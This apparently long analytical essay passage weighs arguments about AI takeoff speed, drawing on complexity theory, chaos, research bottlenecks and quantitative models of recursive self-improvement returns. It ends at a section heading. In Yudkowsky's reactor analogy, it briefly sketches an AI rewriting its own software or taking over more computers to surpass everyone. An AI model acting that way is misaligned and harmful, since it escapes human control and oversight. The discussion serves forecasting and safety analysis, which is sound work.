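Theorists call a problem easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, *n*. The class of such problems is called P. The class NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes far longer. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly, since there are only 44,850 pairs to look at. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one. Tens of thousands of problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast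 method for all. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam thinks the difficulty of creating a mind might grow exponentially with its intelligence, or only with the square or the cube. Theorists would count the latter two as easy problems, but Naam argues that even this much difficulty would prevent a takeoff. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he compares the task with computational chemistry. A dollar buys chemists trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet they still cannot solve the exact equations for systems of more than a few electrons. They use approximations instead, and the computation for even the fastest and least accurate of these grows with the square of the system's size.

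Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also a squared problem, and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. It could design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40 percent. The successor could manage a gain of only √1.41, or 19 percent, and the one after that 9 percent. Multiplied together, all the gains come to

2<sup>1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …</sup> = 2

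so the AI's intelligence would double and then stop rising. An older version of the post, which Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, was harsher. There the AI could only design a successor 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Branwen objects that this makes no sense, because the AI could always copy itself and get a successor that was 100 percent as intelligent.

That objection does not apply to the newer figures, but they still depend on the assumption that every generation works with the same resources. Branwen points out that one could also describe the same relation as each doubling of intelligence taking more compute than the last. An AI that kept obtaining more compute would then keep improving. Naam also took his exponent from an analogy with chemistry, and nobody has measured it for minds.

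Naam's other example, the chip company Intel, does not quite fit his calculation. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which help its engineers design the next ones. Naam notes that this never caused a takeoff, since the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. Under his squared rule, however, each gain should have been smaller than the last. The chip industry kept its pace by adding people and money, which the AI in his calculation cannot do.

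### Branwen's replies, premise by premise

Naam's calculation is about designing minds. Other critics make the broader claim that an AI will run into hard problems in everything it does. Branwen reconstructs their argument from five premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes such as NP.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
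4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

The best evidence against this argument is that computers solve large problems from the hard classes every day. By the formula above, a computer that can run 10<sup>15</sup> steps should manage about 50 cities. Branwen cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities, where 2<sup>*n*</sup> has more than 25,000 digits. The formula describes a method that has to work even on the worst possible map, but real maps have structure that a clever program can exploit. The same is true of the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which asks whether any choice of true and false values for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. One program Branwen mentions turned a planning problem into a formula with almost 20 million variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds,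 not counting translation time. Fortnow remarks in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people now rarely meet a problem they can't solve unless they go looking for one.

Mathematics provides newer evidence. Theorem proving is on Branwen's list of hard tasks, and if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. Nobody has such a method, yet in October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 major open problems, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it received, but a sceptic reasoning from complexity classes in 2022 could not have predicted which ones. Fortnow wrote that year that computers were a long way from filling in the details of his own proofs. In Computational Complexity's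 *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine that within five years they would find the proofs themselves.

Cryptography is the main exception, because code designers choose problems whose typical cases are hard. Breaking codes is the only remaining practical use that Fortnow names for a proof that P equals NP. But attackers can often avoid the hard problem. Branwen lists ways the American intelligence agency NSA has obtained secrets without any mathematical breakthrough, such as intercepting computers in the mail, planting faults in software and stealing keys.

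An agent can also settle for an answer that is nearly optimal. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the best possible one. Removing the last fraction of a percent can take enormous amounts of computing, and a delivery company has little reason to pay for it. Nearly optimal answers are enough for many practical problems, but for some problems they are hard to guarantee. Suppose a city wants to place as few cameras as possible so that every street has one at an end. A simple method never uses more than twice as many cameras as necessary. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on that factor of two is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Good approximations may still be easy to find for typical cities.

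Branwen replies to the third premise that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one works a million times faster because it has better code or special hardware. How much this helps depends on the type of growth. If a problem takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, the faster agent can handle a problem a hundred times larger. If it takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, the faster agent can increase *n* by only about 20. Doubling *n* from 50 to 100 would take about 10<sup>15</sup> times more compute, which better code or chips are unlikely to provide. A constant speedup therefore helps little with exponential problems unless the agent can also use approximations or exploit a problem's structure.

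The theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, argues that if P does not equal NP, this limits brains as well as computers, so it does not tell us how much they can differ, even on exponential problems. A machine could outwit people by having better rules of thumb than they do, without solving every hard problem quickly. This is a strong reply, but it shows only that complexity theory leaves room for machines far above the human level, not that anyone can build them.

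Branwen also suggests changing the problem. If a warehouse owner cannot build a robot that navigates as well as a person, the owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. DeepMind took this approach to protein folding, one of the examples in Naam's post. Its AlphaFold system learned to predict the shapes of proteins from known structures, without solving the equations that Naam considered intractable. But whether an easier version exists depends on the problem, and nobody can promise one in advance.

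Branwen answers the two premises about rewards by pointing to the effects of small advantages in contests and to compounding. An investor who beats the market by one percentage point every year has about 2.7 times as much money after a century as one who matches it. The strength of these replies depends on how closely a given activity resembles a contest or an investment, which varies a great deal.

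Finally, Branwen correctly replies that some supposed limits are only conjectures. On its own, this shows only that those limits are uncertain, because an unproved conjecture may still be correct. In October 2026, however, one of the best-known conjectures of this kind turned out to be false.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The conjecture concerns 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem in which each condition involves three variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, because a method can be too slow for P and still be faster than 2<sup>*cn*</sup>. Theorists used ETH and an even stronger version, SETH, to argue that the known methods for many other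 problems were close to the best possible.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by its AI, that disproves both. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps is about

2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup>

where the *O* stands for an unspecified constant factor. The exponent still grows with *n*, but a little more slowly than *n* itself, so for large enough problems it falls below *cn* for every *c*. Another refutation followed within a day. According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of a similar algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. A single copy writing 50 tokens per second would produce that much text in just over three days.

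The result is a reason to put less trust in theorists' confidence about such limits. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. His co-blogger William Gasarch published an old draft in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that lists the reasons for believing three such assumptions. Besides his own opinion, the main reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. All three assumptions were disproved that October, so those failures turned out to be poor evidence about what an AI could find.

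In his draft, Gasarch gives another reason to believe that P does not equal NP, which he finds more compelling. A fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and that seems too good to be true. He wanted a comparable argument for the other assumptions but knew of none. The October results therefore weaken the case for P ≠ NP less than they might seem to. Fortnow expects the P versus NP question to stay open for a long time because he thinks it requires techniques that AI won't come up with by itself.

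In practice the new algorithm changes almost nothing. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would not fall to half of *n* until *n* reached 2<sup>256</sup>, which is nearly as large as the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own settings that even the better of the real algorithm's two versions tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the programs that people already use for SAT. The table of cities above is also unchanged, because translating a travelling salesman route into a 3-SAT formula takes too many variables for the algorithm to help.

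The other two assumptions disproved in October were about problems that computers can already solve fairly quickly. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the number of steps needed fell from *n*<sup>2</sup> to *n*<sup>1.9992</sup>. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps, before counting any extra time per step. For the other problem, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

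AI has also shown that some limits are real. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic released a machine-checked proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. It shows that if a program may only add and multiply, and can reuse earlier results, the work needed to compute the permanent eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size. Even a superintelligent machine could not avoid this growth within those rules.

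Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in neural networks, and there is now a known limit to how much better algorithms can speed it up. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the best known method in August 2026 for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices took about *n*<sup>2.371</sup> steps. OpenAI's AI reduced the exponent to 2.25 in October, and in November it proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic operations can go lower. Such improvements have so far been of mostly theoretical interest.

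### Chaos

Some questions stay hard even for a machine with unlimited computing power, because the answer depends on facts that it doesn't have. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If the starting error is *δ* and it grows at the rate *λ*, the error after a time *t* is *δ*e<sup>*λt*</sup>. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable limit Δ, which happens at

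*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*)

The range of the forecast therefore grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision. Each tenfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts worked through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). When a ball bounces between the round bumpers of a pinball table, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each bounce. Even if a player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, after twelve bounces the uncertainty is as large as a bumper. The same rule gives the range for less precise measurements:

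| Precision of the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches about 2.4 centimetres |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 12 |

Measuring a ball's position ten million times more precisely lets us predict only ten more bounces, and it makes little sense to measure the position more finely than the size of the ball's atoms. More computing power alone adds no bounces. Although a faster computer can combine more observations and make fewer rounding errors, it can't recover details that nobody measured. Weather forecasters face the same difficulty, which is one reason their forecasts improved only modestly despite an enormous gain in computing power.

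Heninger and his colleague Aysja Johnson concluded that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. If part of the world is chaotic, no amount of intelligence makes it possible to predict that part far ahead, and plans that depend on such predictions will fail. It is hard to know which parts are chaotic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of inflated claims about AI, think that elections are among them. In a passage quoted on Noahpinion, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the unavoidable error. That may be right, but nobody knows how fast errors grow in politics, so we can't calculate a limit comparable to the twelve bounces. Chaos also doesn't prevent statistical predictions. A casino can estimate its yearly earnings from roulette without being able to predict where each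 ball will land.

The best-known reply is that an agent can often control what it can't predict. Branwen quotes it in the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture from around 1950, in which von Neumann promised that "all processes that are unstable we shall control". Small pushes have large effects in an unstable system, so a controller needs little force, and it doesn't have to predict far ahead. Suppose a machine could measure the pinball's position to within a millimetre after every bounce and nudge the ball back on course. The error would grow to about five millimetres before each correction, but no further. Good players do something similar when they stop the ball on a flipper and aim it.

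Control requires more than intelligence, however. The machine needs a way to act on the system, and it has to measure and act faster than errors grow. Von Neumann was speaking about the weather, and more than 75 years later nobody steers storms. The reply is convincing for a factory, an aircraft or a fusion reactor full of sensors and magnets. It is much weaker for an economy or a war, where other people are also trying to steer events toward their own goals.

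### Slow experiments, missing data and human institutions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treated chaos as one limit among several in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed the economic idea that the return to one input depends on how much there is of the others. For example, more planes don't help an air force that has no pilots. Amodei suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and working out which other factors would run short once intelligence was plentiful.

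Amodei thought that the speed of the outside world would often limit what more intelligence could achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to happen in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Data can also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with the same measurements. Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits also slow progress. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

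A formula that programmers know as Amdahl's law shows how waiting limits progress. Suppose a fraction *w* of a project's time goes into steps that thinking can't shorten, and an AI does the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by the factor

speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
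| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting and the other half thinking, thinking ten times faster makes the project about 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would only make it twice as fast. If there is almost no waiting, thinking ten times faster makes the project nearly ten times faster.

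Amodei estimated that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. He was imagining millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, so he expected output to rise far less than the amount of thinking. Under the formula, his estimate would fit a field in which about a tenth of the time is unavoidable waiting.

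The tenfold figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, made by Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI. He argued that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which people could often have made years earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. An AI that noticed such possibilities sooner would save decades, even though cells would grow no faster. He also thought that clinical trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Trials of a drug against ageing would still be slow, because researchers would have to wait for the patients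 to age.

### Why daily life has changed so little

By 2026 there was some evidence to weigh against such estimates. In a post on Noahpinion that year, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that machines smarter than people had already arrived, but people still lived much as before. He wrote that AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, yet slightly more people were driving long-haul trucks than a decade earlier. Most people used AI every day, but employment had not changed much, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing.

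Smith discusses several explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other bottlenecks, much as Amodei's essay would suggest. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that intelligence has a ceiling. He sees it as a measure of how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and he compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower. Past a certain point the ball is almost perfectly round and nobody notices further improvement. Smith had suggested something similar. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao sounds like a fairly smart normal person when the subject is where to have lunch. The reason may be that nobody can be much better than that at choosing a restaurant.

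The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, offers an explanation between these two. People know only a few scattered facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. In mathematics and programming, where the gaps are smooth and a computer can check the results, a better reasoner can achieve remarkable results. Most other questions concern complex systems, and even a better reasoner has to collect new facts to answer them.

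Slow change in daily life doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because a bottleneck, a ceiling and a shortage of facts would all cause it. AI is also still new, and factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around them. The speed of change in mathematics is more informative, because a mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or permit. AI went from filling in details to solving hundreds of open problems there within a few years, so Chollet's ceiling, if it exists, must be well above the human level in at least that field. The contrast with medicine or trucking fits Teslo's bottlenecks and Sosin's missing facts better, though we can't tell from either explanation how long the difference will last.

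Smith himself concludes that AI could still raise productivity greatly even if it never becomes much more intelligent than people. One reason is that more copies of it can be run, and another is that it might learn things no single person knows. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss could write down how to do this, because the skill consists of small tricks spread among many employees. With enough cameras and sensors in a factory, an AI might learn such tricks and suggest improvements much faster than people can. Smith also thinks there may be regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", that are not chaotic but are too complicated for a person to grasp. Human language seems to be an example, since researchers never found simple rules for it but language models learned it anyway. Economies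 and turbulent air might work the same way, but that is a guess.

Limits that hold for one project can also be overcome over a longer period, as Amodei noted about his own list. An AI can't make a mouse grow faster, but it might design a test on cells that provides the information researchers used to get from mice. It could help physicists build the larger accelerator needed to collect missing data. Once waiting takes up most of the remaining time, such changes help more than faster thinking. If a ten-year project includes one year of waiting, infinitely fast thinking shortens it to a year. Also cutting the wait to ten weeks would make the project about 50 times faster than it was originally. But somebody first has to invent and build the new test or machine, working at the speed of the old ones, and persuade regulators to trust it. The Large Hadron Collider took about 14 years from approval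 to its first beam.

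## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Unlike a particle accelerator, an AI system can help build its successor. A system that finds a better algorithm can use it to think faster or run more copies of itself, and then look for the next improvement. The rounds get shorter if each improvement helps the researchers more than it makes the next one harder to find, and longer if the difficulty rises faster.

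### Felten's equation

In his post for Princeton CITP, Felten put the sceptical case into one equation. He assumed that the speed at which a machine's intelligence *I* grows is proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = log *I*

After a time *T*, intelligence has reached about *T* log *T*, so it grows only slightly faster than a straight line. With natural logarithms, it rises by about 9 units per unit of time at *T* = 1,000 and by about 17 at *T* = 1,000,000. The later machine is almost 2,000 times as intelligent as the earlier one but improves itself less than twice as fast.

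Reinvestment achieves even less in Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle" than it does for Felten's machine, which keeps improving because it keeps working. In the fizzle, an AI puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself and gets back log *w*, which it adds to *w* for the next attempt. If *w* is 1,000, the first return is 6.908. The next is log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and all later returns round to the same number.

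The logarithm in both versions comes from tasks such as chess. But even if capability rises only with the logarithm of compute, research output may rise much faster than capability.

### Logarithmic returns that still compound

Suppose that capability *S* follows the logarithm of effective compute *C*, so that *S* = *a* ln *C*. Suppose also that each extra unit of capability multiplies research output by the same factor, so that output equals e<sup>*bS*</sup>. Putting the first formula into the second gives

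output = e<sup>*ab* ln *C*</sup> = *C*<sup>*ab*</sup>

The exponential cancels the logarithm, leaving a power law. Here *a* is how much capability compute adds, and *b* is how much capability affects research.

If each unit of research output adds a fixed amount to effective compute, then d*C*/d*t* is proportional to *C*<sup>*ab*</sup>. When *ab* is 1, effective compute grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. When *ab* is larger, the doublings get shorter. When it is smaller, they get longer, but growth doesn't stop. At *ab* = 0.5, effective compute eventually grows with the square of time. Felten's equation describes the case where research output is proportional to *S* instead of e<sup>*bS*</sup>.

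Nobody has measured *b* well, but *ab* can be roughly estimated from Greenblatt's mixture for a tenfold increase in effective compute (three times the copies, 1.25 times the speed and 1.2 standard deviations of ability). Before any loss from working in parallel, if each standard deviation doubles what a researcher achieves, output rises 8.6 times and *ab* is about 0.94. If each one triples it, output rises 14 times and *ab* is about 1.15. A fairly ordinary disagreement about how much talent matters in AI research is therefore enough to change whether the estimate of *ab* is above or below 1.

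### The proportionality thesis and returns on reinvestment

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis, which says that better designers produce proportionately better designs. If people build an AI 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, and each AI builds a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence doubles in a little over seven generations and grows a thousandfold in 73.

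Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. The gains might shrink from one generation to the next, intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be much better at design.

The thesis also measures time in generations rather than years. Seventy-three generations take seventy-three years if each needs a year of research, but less than a year and a half if each needs a week. A forecast of takeoff speed has to include how long a generation takes and how that changes.

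As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a relatively small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections are sound, and they leave the thesis without much support, though they don't show that it is false.

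Yudkowsky turned the thesis into a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it applies its improved abilities to itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If *k* is the average number of neutrons that result from one neutron, the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially when it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

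The neutron level grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without that delay, a *k* of 1.0006 would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. The length of each cycle therefore matters as much as the return on it. For AI, a cycle that needs a new chip factory takes years, while one that needs only new software might take days.

Yudkowsky described what each range of *k* might look like for AI. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI systems join an economy of billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually as they do more of the work. He attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year. If *k* is well above 1, an AI rewrites its software or takes over more computers and surpasses everyone else.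 Yudkowsky thought this last case likely because people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, so we can learn little from human history about a system that can.

He said that he did not intend the reactor as an argument by analogy, and it does mislead in one respect. A reactor's chain reaction doubles at a fixed interval if *k* is constant and above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. AI software may do neither, because its doublings may become steadily shorter, or become longer while the software still improves.

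### Falling research productivity

Thorstad expects cycles of self-improvement to become longer. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that this decline happens because the remaining discoveries are harder to make, not because of who is doing the research, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it. Even a small decline per cycle would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

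He cites an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, a figure from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study, reported that research productivity was falling by about 6.8 percent a year, which halves it every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell across the industries, products and companies they examined.

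But the same figures can be used against Thorstad's conclusion. If chip density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while the 18-fold increase in research effort amounts to about four doublings. Density therefore doubled roughly five times for every doubling of effort. If the researchers had been programs whose number doubled whenever density did, their number would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work.

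Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* also questions the baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first. On this view, it should not surprise us that such a step needs more researchers. Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on whether we count an idea as a fixed amount of improvement or a fixed percentage.

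Returns to research effort look far worse in the American economy as a whole. From 1948 to 2014, its productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year while its research effort grew by 5.15 percent, so a doubling of effort went with only about 0.27 doublings of productivity. However, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed these data and could not rule out that the measured effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity rose so steadily together that the 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for separating the effect of effort from the growing difficulty of ideas. The paper also cites critics who found that the conclusions, especially for chips, depend on which reasonable measure of research effort is used.

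Thorstad is right that ideas usually get harder to find, and he notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include this. But he still needs to compare the growth in difficulty with the growth in effort that better AI would provide.

Thorstad's criticism of Nick Bostrom is stronger because it addresses a model that leaves out the growing difficulty of improvement. Bostrom calculates how fast an AI's intelligence grows by dividing the effort spent on improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In one of his examples, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so each percentage gain takes the same effort however advanced the AI already is. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18. Bostrom justified the assumption by imagining that capacity doubles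 every 18 months with constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software. Thorstad replies that the chip industry's effort was far from constant, and that doubling hardware does not double intelligence.

### How long each doubling takes

Economists describe the race between effort and difficulty with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil and colleagues write it as

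(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *A*<sup>−*β*</sup> *I*<sup>*λ*</sup>

The left side is the growth rate of *A*, here the efficiency of AI software. *I* is now research effort, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better, and *λ* is the exponent of the parallelization penalty. The returns to research are *r* = *λ*/*β*. When software and effort both grow exponentially, *r* also equals the growth rate of software divided by that of effort.

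For AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, we can find out what *r* implies without solving the equation. Leave the parallelization penalty aside for a moment. By definition, software doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research doubles once. To double software once, cumulative research therefore has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, and each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. But each doubling of efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The time needed is thus multiplied by

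2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

With a first doubling of six months, this gives:

| Returns to research, *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings (months) | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 510 years |
| 1 | the same | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |

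When *r* is 0.5, the doublings soon take so long that takeoff is slow. Efficiency grows linearly, a little more slowly than intelligence does in Felten's equation. An *r* of 0.5 also matches the squared difficulty that Naam assumed, but here growth continues because research accumulates.

When *r* is 1, progress is steady. When it is 2, takeoff is fast, and the sum of all the doublings is

6 / (1 − 2<sup>−1/2</sup>) ≈ 20.5 months

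Without a limit, efficiency would become infinite at that point, but some limit would stop it first. A parallelization exponent of 0.5 would delay that point to about 38 months but would not change the value of *r* that separates speeding up from slowing down.

"Fast" here describes the shape of the curve. Even the 20-month case is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. But a large AI workforce might finish the first doubling much sooner than people would. If it took one month instead of six, every time in the table would be a sixth as long, and the series with *r* = 2 would end in less than three and a half months. With *r* = 0.5, progress would still soon become slow, since the seventh doubling alone would take more than five years.

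The calculation assumes that better software only adds researchers. If it also makes them more capable, research output rises as *A*<sup>*ab*</sup>, and each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − *ab*</sup> times as long as the last. Progress then speeds up if *ab* × *r* exceeds 1. With *ab* at 1.15, the value from Greenblatt's mixture, *r* would have to exceed only 0.87 rather than 1.

### Published estimates of *r*

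The most detailed evidence comes from the chess engine Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into savings of computing power, and measured effort by the number of test games completed per day on its developers' shared testing platform. They had much less data for four other kinds of software. For each, they used one published figure for the average speed of progress and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

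| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range | Growth of efficiency divided by growth of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | varied | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

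The range for chess follows from the standard error of 0.15. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and its data are among the weakest. The two-year doubling time is based on the usual figure for Moore's law and a remark in a study's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Other forecasts already use these results. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites Erdil and colleagues for an *r* of about 1.25 and divides an assumed *λ* of 0.4 by it to get a difficulty exponent of 0.32. It allows about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in that exponent. If the range is centred on 0.32, *r* could be anywhere between about 0.4 and 4. A nearby calculation in GATE's documentation uses a *λ* of 0.14. With the difficulty exponent still at 0.32, that would lower *r* to 0.44 and change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

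In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a central value of 1.2 for *r* and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If we spread our belief evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that *r* exceeds 1 is only about 58 percent. Their agreement with GATE is weak confirmation because both forecasts draw on the same small body of evidence.

### Why the data do not settle whether *r* is above 1

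More careful statistics would narrow some of these ranges, but the choice of method alone can move an estimate across the threshold. Stockfish became 55 percent more efficient per year while its testing grew by 23 percent per year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, while the fitted model gives 0.83. Division works well only when both quantities have grown steadily for a long time. Stockfish's testing has not, and much of the engine's progress came in one jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network.

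The estimate of *r* depends just as much on the measure of effort. Suppose software in some field doubled in efficiency six times while the number of people working on the leading programs doubled eight times and the number in the whole field doubled four times. Then *r* is about 0.75 by the first measure of effort and 1.5 by the second. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures often grow faster in young fields because they start from a lower base, but found no principled way to choose between narrow and broad measures with so little data. People may also put more effort into a field because it looks promising, which makes it hard to tell whether effort caused the progress or followed it.

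These may not be the right fields to draw on. None of the five estimates concerns language models, and making a chess engine faster does not increase the number of programmers working on chess engines. For an AI workforce, the relevant efficiency is how much research a given set of chips can do. Researchers usually measure something else, such as the compute needed to train a model to a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues' work on transformers suggests that even this measure depends on the scale of the model.

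The compute available for experiments also grew during the human research behind these estimates. Ignoring that growth makes *r* look too high for AI working on a fixed stock of chips. Leaving out the gains in researchers' ability has the opposite effect, making acceleration look less likely than it is, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Near the threshold, which side *r* is on also matters less than one might expect. If the first doubling takes six months, the chess estimate of 0.83 implies a thousandfold improvement in ten to eleven years, while Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 implies one in a little over three. That difference is substantial for a government trying to prepare, but much smaller than the gap between 510 years and 20 months in the earlier table. It becomes dramatic only if the slowdown or speedup continues through many more doublings, which depends on how much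 room for improvement there is.

### Growth that ends at a limit

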